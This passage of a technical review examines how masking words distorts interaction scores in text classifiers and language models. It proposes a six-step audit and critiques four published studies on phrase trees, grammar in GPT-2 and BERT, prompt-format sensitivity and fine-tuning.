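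The paper's evidence on explanations concerns single features, not pairs. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP picked out patches that preserved the prediction better after MCal. In a case study with GPT-4o mini, the symptom "hematuria" gained importance, which a doctor may find plausible.

### Retraining explains a different model

Jain and colleagues point out that a retrained network is a surrogate, so findings about it may not hold for the original. More computation doesn't solve this problem. The two networks' interactions can differ greatly even if both give identical outputs on complete sentences.

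Suppose that in the training data, one in five reviews containing "good" has "not" in front of it. A network trained on masked copies learns that a mask near "good" may be hiding a "not". In the example game, the probability of being positive is 0.88 for "good" alone and 0.12 for "not good". The retrained network should score "good" among masks at 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73, or about 1.0 in log-odds instead of 2.0. If nothing else changes, the discrete derivative of "not" and "good" in the empty context falls from −3.0 to −2.0. The retrained network handles the mask more sensibly, but an auditor of the original classifier would get the wrong number.

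Hase and colleagues avoid this objection by making the retrained network the one that people use. Someone still building a classifier can do the same with a small loss of accuracy, which leaves only one model to explain. An auditor can't replace a finished product's model, so retraining can show that an interaction depends on how a network handles masks, but it can't give the interaction's correct value for the product.

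The same question applies to MCal, though less strongly. MCal is trained to predict the full text's label from the words left after masking, so the value function reflects less of what the classifier does with an input and more of what can be predicted from part of it.

### What recalibration can and can't change

For a classifier with a single score, such as the log-odds of "positive", MCal with one formula replaces v(T) by αv(T) + β in every coalition. The constant β cancels in the discrete derivative, and what remains is α times the old value. All interactions shrink or grow by the same factor. If α is positive, their order and their signs stay as they were, and a pair with an artefact of −0.06 still has one after the correction. A single recalibration therefore can't separate real interactions from false ones. (If the network produces two logits and the formula uses both, the corrected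 log-odds mix the interactions of the two, and then the order can change.)

With a separate formula for each number of words, the score becomes

$$v'(T)=\alpha_{|T|}\,v(T)+\beta_{|T|}.$$

The βs act like the function h and shift all pairs equally, while the αs change pairs by different amounts. The αs can exactly undo the loss of confidence in the earlier example, because multiplying by n/|T| restores a plain sum. But they can also distort scores that needed no correction. The next table shows the effect of two corrections on the example game, which contains no artefacts. The first halves every score. The second multiplies the scores of one-word texts by 0.5 and those of two-word texts by 0.75, and leaves the scores of longer texts unchanged.

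| Pair | Original BII | All scores halved | Scaled by number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −2.70 | −1.35 | −2.33 |
| all, that | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| all, good | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.85 |
| not, all | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.20 |

The second correction breaks the tie between two pairs and reverses the sign of a third. It is plausible, since a method that predicts the label of the complete text should be less confident when only one word is available.

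Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, developed ReCalX, a correction of this second type that divides the logits by a number depending on the masking rate. It reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy for every image and tabular model they tested, while a single divisor chosen on complete inputs sometimes made the mismatch worse. For most of the models, the mismatch grew with the masking rate, but for ResNet-50 it was worst when little was masked. Because the pattern differs between models, one should measure the effect of masking on one's own classifier before correcting anything. Decker et al. didn't test text models or interactions.

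Anyone who uses such a correction should publish the interactions before and after it. The formulas should also change smoothly with the masking rate. If there is a separate formula for every 10 per cent of masking, two masked versions of a 20-word text that differ by a single word may get different formulas, and the jump between the formulas becomes part of the discrete derivative.

### An audit in six steps

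To measure the skew at each masking rate, the analyst takes a few hundred texts with balanced labels, masks 10 per cent of the words, then 20 per cent and so on, and records the share of each predicted class and the mean log-odds. The mean log-odds are more useful. They lie on a straight line if the classifier adds up word effects and masks only remove them, or if each mask also shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A curved line means that pairs interact on average, because of either the masks or the words. A sharp bend at the low end suggests a reaction to the first mask, and one at the high end suggests a reaction to blank text.

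One check is to repeat the measurement with other replacements. The mask token, an attention mask, deletion and sampled words make a reasonable set. The comparison should use rankings, since the sizes of the interactions will differ anyway. The overlap expected by chance is small, because two random lists of ten pairs out of 190 share about half a pair on average. Two runs with the same replacement but different coalitions show how much agreement the sampling noise allows. A pair that ranks high with only one replacement shouldn't be reported as a finding about the classifier. Agreement between replacements is limited evidence, because they all remove the same words and may leave the same kind of fragment. On the bracket languages, even which replacements were good and which were useless depended on the task.

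To compare light with heavy masking, the analyst averages each leading pair's discrete derivative over contexts with at most two other words missing, and separately over contexts with at least two-thirds missing. With 50 contexts of each kind, this takes 400 model calls per pair. An interaction that appears only under heavy masking is part of the classifier's behaviour on fragments, and the analyst can report it that way. However, a difference between the two averages does not prove that there is an artefact. In the example game, "not" and "good" interact less strongly in the full sentence because "all that" softens the negation.

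**Control pairs** are pairs of words that have no reason to interact, such as "Tuesday" and "camera". If they score as high as the pair of interest, the scores reflect something other than the words' joint meaning. Controls should have similar single-word effects to the pair of interest, because the classifier that loses confidence under masking gave strong words high interactions with everything. They should also have similar positions, distances and parts of speech. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six attribution methods on an older and a newer classifier of the BERT family and traces preferences for particular words and positions to the method, the model and the random seed. In the older model, the preference for certain positions arose mostly towards the end of the text. The paper studies single-word scores, but interaction scores for pairs near the end may well have the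 same problem.

A pair that is no different from its 19 controls still has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. An analyst who tests ten pairs and wants an overall error rate of 5 per cent needs 199 controls for each pair, most of which will have to come from other sentences of similar length. A control pair may also have a real interaction. "Unrelated" is a judgement about English, and the classifier may have learned to combine "Tuesday" and "camera" from a quirk in its data. If a single control stands out, it is worth checking the training texts before attributing its score to masking.

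Jain and colleagues describe a 2018 sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which requires an explanation method to give different results for a trained network and an untrained one. To apply it here, the analyst keeps the architecture and tokeniser, replaces the weights with random numbers, and computes the same index on the same sentences. The untrained network's scores vary much less, so again only the rankings are comparable. If the two rankings are similar, the order comes from the architecture, the positions of the words or whatever replaces the masked words. A different ranking is expected and proves little, because a network can also learn an odd reaction to masks during training.

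Two variants are more demanding. The first trains the same network on the same texts with shuffled labels, so that it encounters the words but learns nothing true about sentiment. The second trains several copies with different seeds. If the copies agree on complete sentences but disagree on masked ones, the interactions depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine, a problem that Hase and colleagues warn about.

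**The last step is to confirm the strongest pairs with four grammatical sentences instead of masks.** The analyst swaps each word for another that fits the sentence but lacks the meaning under test. The log-odds below are invented.

| | good | French |
|---|---|---|
| **not** | The film was not good: −1.9 | The film was not French: −0.6 |
| **also** | The film was also good: +2.4 | The film was also French: +0.3 |

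The interaction is −1.9 + 0.6 − 2.4 + 0.3 = −3.4. All four sentences have the same length and word order, and all are sentences that people write. The result still depends on the substitutes. "Also good" may count as faint praise, and a classifier trained on art-house reviews may score "French" as positive. Choosing five substitutes for each word in advance gives 25 such squares from 36 sentences (the original, five with one word swapped, five with the other, and 25 with both). The spread of the 25 results shows how much the interaction varies with the choice of substitutes.

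| With masks | With swapped words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| strong | strong, same sign | the classifier combines the words in ordinary text |
| strong | near zero | a masking artefact, or an interaction confined to fragments |
| near zero | strong | the masks hid the interaction, or the substitutes caused it |
| strong | strong, opposite sign | the substitutes carry meanings of their own, so the analyst needs others |

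This test can also show whether masking caused the interaction of −0.06 in the review with ten words of praise, which no calculation on the masked scores could. The analyst replaces two of those words with neutral ones in an ordinary sentence. If the interaction remains, the masks didn't cause it, but measuring such a small effect takes many sentences.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Some interactions can't be tested with four natural sentences. In "not all that good", the phrase "all that" needs the negation, so replacing "not" with "also" gives "also all that good", which is as odd as a masked text. The analyst has to test "not" and "good" in another sentence, such as the one about the film, and the result then applies to that sentence rather than the original.

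Swaps also can't confirm the value of an index, because most of the contexts in a long sentence are fragments with no grammatical counterpart. The four-sentence test can show that "not" and "good" interact in text that people write, and it can show the sign and rough strength of that interaction. It can't independently estimate how strongly they interact when half of the other words are missing, which is mostly what the BII of a long sentence measures.

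There is no answer to the question of how a finished classifier would have scored a text if a word had been truly absent, with no trace of its removal. Hase and colleagues observe that if masked texts had been ordinary inputs during training, the result would have been a different model. The existing classifier can only score the inputs it receives, and every input with a word removed contains a mask, a gap, a hidden position or another word.

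## What published studies found in text models, and which checks they passed

A word interaction measured with masks is more convincing if it persists with a different replacement for the masked words, if the method recovers interactions known in advance, and if the effect also appears when real words are swapped in an ordinary sentence. This section examines how far four published studies of text models meet this standard. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for explaining classifiers. The other three draw conclusions about language models. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) studies grammar and idioms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small changes in prompt format. *Reconciling Contradictory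 Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows interactions through supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on example answers.

| Subject | Models | Output score | Index | Replacement | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | BERT, ELMo, LSTM, convolutional network, transformer | logit of the predicted class | Shapley interactions of phrases | padding vector | every word |
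| Grammar and idioms | GPT-2, BERT | probabilities of all possible tokens | a form of Shapley-Taylor | padding token | pairs from up to 50 tokens |
| Prompt format | 50 open language models | log-odds of the correct answer | AND-OR interactions | one special token per model | 13 words in a typical example |
| Fine-tuning | five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | log-odds of the first answer token | AND-OR interactions | a fixed vector | fewer than 10 words or phrases |

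### Trees of neighbouring phrases

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues define a phrase's interaction benefit as the Shapley value of the whole phrase, treated as one word, minus the Shapley value that each of its words has when the phrase's other words are missing. For "not" and "good" in the example game, this gives −1.4 + 1.0 − 2.2 = −2.60, the same as the SII. For a longer phrase, the benefit is the sum of all the interactions inside it.

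The method builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring words or phrases with the highest interaction ratio. This ratio is the size of the pair's interaction divided by a total that includes that interaction, the Shapley values of both members, and their interactions with the neighbours on either side. In "not all that good", the ratio is 0.11 for "not" and "all", 0.25 for "all" and "that", and 0.24 for "that" and "good". These joins produce the following tree.

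| Step | Joined parts | Interaction between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "all" and "that" | +0.70 |
| 2 | "all that" and "good" | +0.50 |
| 3 | "not" and "all that good" | −2.40 |

The three interactions sum to −1.20, which is the sentence's score (−0.2) minus the sum of the scores each word gets alone (1.0). As with LS-Tree, the result doesn't isolate the interaction between "not" and "good", which appears only in the last step, mixed with other effects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues consider interactions between distant phrases usually small enough to ignore, but negation is an obvious exception.

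The tree is therefore better suited to showing how a classifier builds up a phrase than to finding interacting pairs.

### Grammar and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text, and BERT predicts a hidden one. Singhvi and colleagues measured how pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text interact in these predictions. Let f be the list of probabilities for all possible tokens. Their score for tokens i and j is

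$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_{-i})-f(x_{-j})+f(x_{-ij})\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where the minus signs in the subscripts mark removed tokens and the double bars give the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares.

The paper calls this the Shapley-Taylor index, but the formula doesn't average over contexts. The paper defines its symbol for f as an average contribution over coalitions, but under that definition the denominator would be the contribution of an empty set of tokens, which is zero. The formula works only as the discrete derivative in the full context, for all output probabilities at once. It measures a length, so it has no sign and can't distinguish a reversal from an intensification.

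In both GPT-2 and BERT, the scores fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart and as they moved away from the predicted token. At short distances, GPT-2 had much higher scores than BERT. Singhvi and colleagues then compared only pairs with the same two distances, which is a good control because position had the largest effect. Among these pairs, they correlated the interaction score with the number of grammatical links between the two tokens. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so tokens separated by fewer links interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for tokens that were far apart.

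Pairs of tokens within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" also tended to interact more than other pairs. In BERT this held at all distances and was clearest when the predicted token was nearby, while in GPT-2 it appeared only at longer distances. Pieces of the same word interacted less than average in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues suggest this is because such pieces are easy to predict from context.

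If the true correlations were all zero, about half of the significant ones would be positive. The consistent direction is therefore good evidence that the score is related to grammar, but weaker evidence that the models combine grammatically related words. The formula uses probabilities rather than log-odds, so with two possible tokens it gives a score of 0.40 to two words that each add 2.0 to the log-odds without interacting. This means words with strong separate effects can get high interaction scores, and words may have stronger effects when they are close to the predicted token or belong to an idiom. Comparing pairs with similar separate effects would show how much of the result remains.

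The choice of padding token could also affect the results. GPT-2 came without one, so its users usually pad with the end-of-document marker. If Singhvi and colleagues did the same, replacing the later token of a pair would mark the earlier one as part of a different document. The earlier token would then have less influence, and the formula would count this as an interaction. The main language experiments use only padding, and they include neither a model with known interactions nor edits with real words.

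### The claim that a network encodes only a few strong interactions

The studies of prompt format and fine-tuning both assume that a few strong interactions account for almost everything a network does with a given text. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put the usual number at 50 to 150. The interactions come in two kinds. An AND interaction is a Möbius coefficient, which adds its effect when every word in a set is present. An OR interaction adds its effect when at least one of the words is present. The score of a coalition T is then

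$$v(T)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\subseteq T}I^{\text{and}}_S+\sum_{S\cap T\ne\varnothing}I^{\text{or}}_S.$$

OR interactions can describe redundant words with fewer terms. For "great" and "excellent", which score 2.0 each alone and 2.0 together, the AND form needs +2.0 for each word and −2.0 for the pair, while the OR form needs a single term of +2.0. A positive OR interaction between two words therefore corresponds to a negative SII and BII.

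A text of n words has 2ⁿ scores but nearly twice as many possible AND and OR terms, so infinitely many combinations fit the scores exactly. The procedure splits each score into an AND part and an OR part and chooses the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects.

An exact fit alone can't show that a network computes its output from these interactions, because any list of numbers, even random ones, can be fitted exactly in this way. Both papers nonetheless present the fit as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

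Sparsity, the finding that most effects are close to zero, is better evidence because random scores would not normally have it. Qin and colleagues report that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions reproduce the scores of all masked inputs with little error. A 13-word input has 16,384 AND and OR interactions, so 3 to 5 per cent is about 490 to 820 terms. That is far fewer than the 8,192 scores these terms reproduce, but too many for a person to read. A control that shuffled the scores among the masked inputs and repeated the procedure would show how much of the sparsity comes from the choice of split.

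There is also a proof that AND interactions are sparse, published by Ren, Gao, Shen and Zhang in 2024. It assumes three conditions that are together sufficient:

- No set of more than M words has an effect of its own.
- The average score never falls as more words are left in the text.
- The average score doesn't fall too steeply when words are removed. If ū(k) is the average score with k words left, minus the blank score, then ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)ᵖ ū(k) for every k′ ≤ k and some fixed positive p.

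The first condition alone can rule out many interactions. If M were 3, a 13-word text could have at most 377 AND interactions instead of 8,191. The second condition fails in the example game, where the average score is 0.25 with one word, 0 with two, −0.6 with three and −0.2 with four. It also fails for the log-odds of "negative", which fall from 0.6 to 0.2 when the last word is restored. The proof therefore doesn't cover this game, although the game is sparse, because the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

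The last two conditions concern masked text, so whether they hold depends on what replaces the masked words. A network that reacts badly to masks may violate the third condition. Even if the interactions are sparse, some of the strongest may come from the masks. Suppose a classifier's score drops by 3.0 only when every word is masked. In the AND-OR form, this is a single OR interaction of +3.0 among all the words. If the score instead drops by 3.0 when any word is masked, it is a single AND interaction of the same size among all the words. Because each artefact is only one interaction, searching for the sparsest explanation won't remove it.

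### The step that removes small noise

A coefficient for k words is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ scores, so small errors in the scores can produce large errors in the coefficients. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore adjust every score before calculating the interactions, by at most 1 per cent of the difference between the full text's score and the blank text's score. They choose the adjustments that make the interactions sparsest.

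The next table shows how errors grow with the size of the set and how far the adjustments can change a coefficient. The third column applies when the errors in all scores are independent and equal in size. The last column combines the AND and OR parts and gives the largest possible change as a percentage of the difference between the full and blank scores.

| Words in the set | Scores in the coefficient | Error compared with one score | Largest change from the adjustments |
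|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 times | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 times | 16% |
| 7 | 128 | 11 times | 128% |
| 9 | 512 | 23 times | 512% |

The step hardly matters for a pair of words. In the example game, it could change the coefficient of "not" and "good" by at most 0.008. But it could erase the coefficient of a nine-word set even if that coefficient were five times as large as the total difference the explanation is meant to account for. It can't do this for every set at once, because each adjustment also changes other coefficients. The number of large sets that count as strong still depends on the step, and a researcher can easily report the count with and without it.

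The adjustments are sensible if the errors come from rounding or other measurement noise. They don't remove masking artefacts, which can be much larger than 1 per cent and affect many scores in the same direction.

### Prompt format

Qin and colleagues gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details, such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS" or "A." and "A)". They masked words in the question and the answer options, but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For each interaction, they compared its effect I in one format with its effect I′ in another:

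$$\frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2}.$$

An interaction counts as 0 if its effect stays the same between formats and 2 if the effect changes sign. The sensitivity score is the average of these values over all interactions that reach about a tenth of the strongest one in at least one format. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.62 to 0.61, which counts as 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.52 to −0.06, which counts as 2.

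The models' average scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. When the new format changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept their sign and approximate size. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models and when prompts included solved examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, had higher sensitivity than ordinary ones.

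A score near 1.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated sets of interactions, with random signs and sizes spread evenly from zero to a maximum, would score 1.39 on average. Only three of the 50 models score lower. The comparison is rough because most real interactions are close to zero, which pushes the score for unrelated sets nearer to 2. Matching each interaction with a random one from the other format would give the right baseline for each model.

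Sets of many words were the most sensitive, and the factors that stabilised a model mainly helped sets of few words. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent complex patterns unstably. The table of errors suggests a simpler explanation, that small errors in the scores add up in large sets. A coefficient for all 13 words combines 8,192 scores, which makes independent errors in the scores about 90 times as large. The models ran with 16-bit numbers, which are 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Rounding scores in that range would by itself give the coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the coefficients of large sets are mostly noise, improving the model will not make them stable. Qin and colleagues describe the AND-OR split without the step that removes small noise.

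Qin and colleagues also used different replacement tokens for different models. For Llama-2-7B, they used the token for unknown words. For 20 of the 25 Qwen models they used the end-of-document marker, and for four others a token meant for padding images. They state that the mask token introduces no unnatural input, but they didn't test this with a second token. Their claim is hard to accept for the end-of-document marker, which separates documents in training.

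The choice of replacement token may have affected one comparison. Qwen2-7B has a sensitivity of 1.578 and its fine-tuned version 1.368. This gap of 0.21 is the largest among the study's 15 such pairs, and this is the only pair where the listed replacement token differs between the two versions. The fine-tuned version received the end-of-document marker and the original a separate padding token. One pair isn't enough to show that the token caused the gap, but measuring both versions with the same token would take little work. The fine-tuned version is also less sensitive in 13 of the other 14 pairs, so the general finding doesn't depend on this pair.

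Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis with 16 thresholds for a strong interaction, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They also found that models with lower sensitivity gave more consistent answers across formats. Because those answers come from complete prompts without masks, this finding is useful evidence for the sensitivity score as a whole, but not for any particular interaction. In a further experiment, the researchers paraphrased instructions with real words but still used masks to measure the interactions in each version. None of these experiments is a known-answer test or replaces the interacting words with real alternatives.

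### Fine-tuning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five different models, with some overlap between tasks. They trained four to name the emotions in Reddit comments, two to answer legal questions and one to follow general instructions. The emotion task is the closest to text classification. They compared the strong interactions before fine-tuning with those at later stages and sorted them into removed, preserved and new ones.

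Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions usually involved many words, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled. Almost none appeared in a second model with a different architecture. The preserved interactions involved fewer words and cancelled less. In most cases, more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in the second model with the same sign. Later training mainly added interactions that resembled the removed ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning first removes noise and then makes the model overfit, so that it learns details of the training examples that don't help with new ones.

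The comparison with a second model can wrongly count a meaningful interaction as specific to one model, because the second model had been fine-tuned on the same data. If fine-tuning removes the interaction from both models, it is still present in the original version of the first but missing from the fine-tuned version of the second. Comparing the two models before fine-tuning would avoid this.

The preserved interactions also had an advantage because they were selected for staying strong throughout training. They cancelled less partly because the preserved set was small and the removed set was large. Among 100 effects of equal size and random sign, about 8 per cent of the total strength remains after cancellation on average, compared with about 25 per cent among ten effects.

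In another test, preserved interactions alone predicted the target token better than removed ones did. But effects that cancel sum to log-odds near zero, which gives a probability near 0.5, so this test partly measures the cancellation again.

The claim about overfitting has better support, because the later interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss widened, and that gap doesn't depend on masks. Training for 30 passes through the data makes overfitting likely anyway. The claim that the early stage removes noise depends much more on the measurement. If the scores contain small errors, the coefficients of large sets will appear and disappear with random signs and won't match those of another model. The removed interactions behave the same way, so the noise may come from the measurement rather than the model.

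Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used one fixed vector in place of removed words. They did not run a known-answer test or try edits with real words. The two most useful further runs would be one without the noise step and one with a different replacement for removed words. If the same interactions disappear early in both, the conclusion about fine-tuning would be much stronger.

### What a report of word interactions should state

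Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that score single features, based on the choices that determine what a score means. They consider a score's dependence on the reference input a failure only if researchers don't name the reference or if they present their score as the one correct answer. When two methods disagree, they recommend treating the disagreement as real only if it remains after researchers check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then compare the replacements, and then compare each method's sampling error with a run that uses more model calls.

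The same principles apply to word interactions, which involve a few more choices. Besides the index, the number of model calls and seeds, the intervals and the number of pairs examined, a report should state:

- the model, the label or token that the analyst scored, and whether the score is a probability, a logit or log-odds;
- the players, and any text that stayed in place throughout;
- the exact replacement for removed words, listed separately for each model if it differs;
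- for AND-OR interactions, the threshold for a strong effect and the results with and without the noise step;
- the numerical precision of the model's scores;
- how the strongest pairs ranked with a second replacement;
- which known-answer test the method passed, and on what kind of model;
- the result of swapping real words for the pairs that support the main conclusion, or a statement that nobody has done this.
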